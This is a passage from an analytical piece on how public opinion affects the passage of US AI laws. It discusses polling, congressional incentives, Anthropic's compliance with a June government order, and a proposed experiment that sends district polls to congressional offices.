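Stable public support cannot by itself explain why AI laws pass at one time and fail at another. Most Americans wanted binding rules in 2023, but Congress had not passed a general AI safety law by the end of 2026. If it passes one in 2027, the main reasons will be who sits in Congress and what they fear from the industry. Public opinion could still matter by making such a law safe for them to support. So far, public opinion has most clearly influenced decisions that left existing powers in place, as in the Senate, and decisions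 that voters made themselves, as in the local ballots.

The effect of perceived legitimacy is harder to see, because almost all of these polls measured support for rules. The June order was the closest thing to a test of it. Anthropic disputed the grounds but obeyed at once under threat of criminal and civil penalties, so its obedience doesn't show that it considered the order legitimate.

Researchers could test the influence of public opinion directly by sending a random half of congressional offices a poll of their own districts before a vote on AI. If those members then voted more in line with their voters than the others did, that would show the poll had changed their decisions. The poll would need to describe the bill's terms, including who can block a model and on what evidence, because members on both sides can already cite the majority that favors regulation in general.
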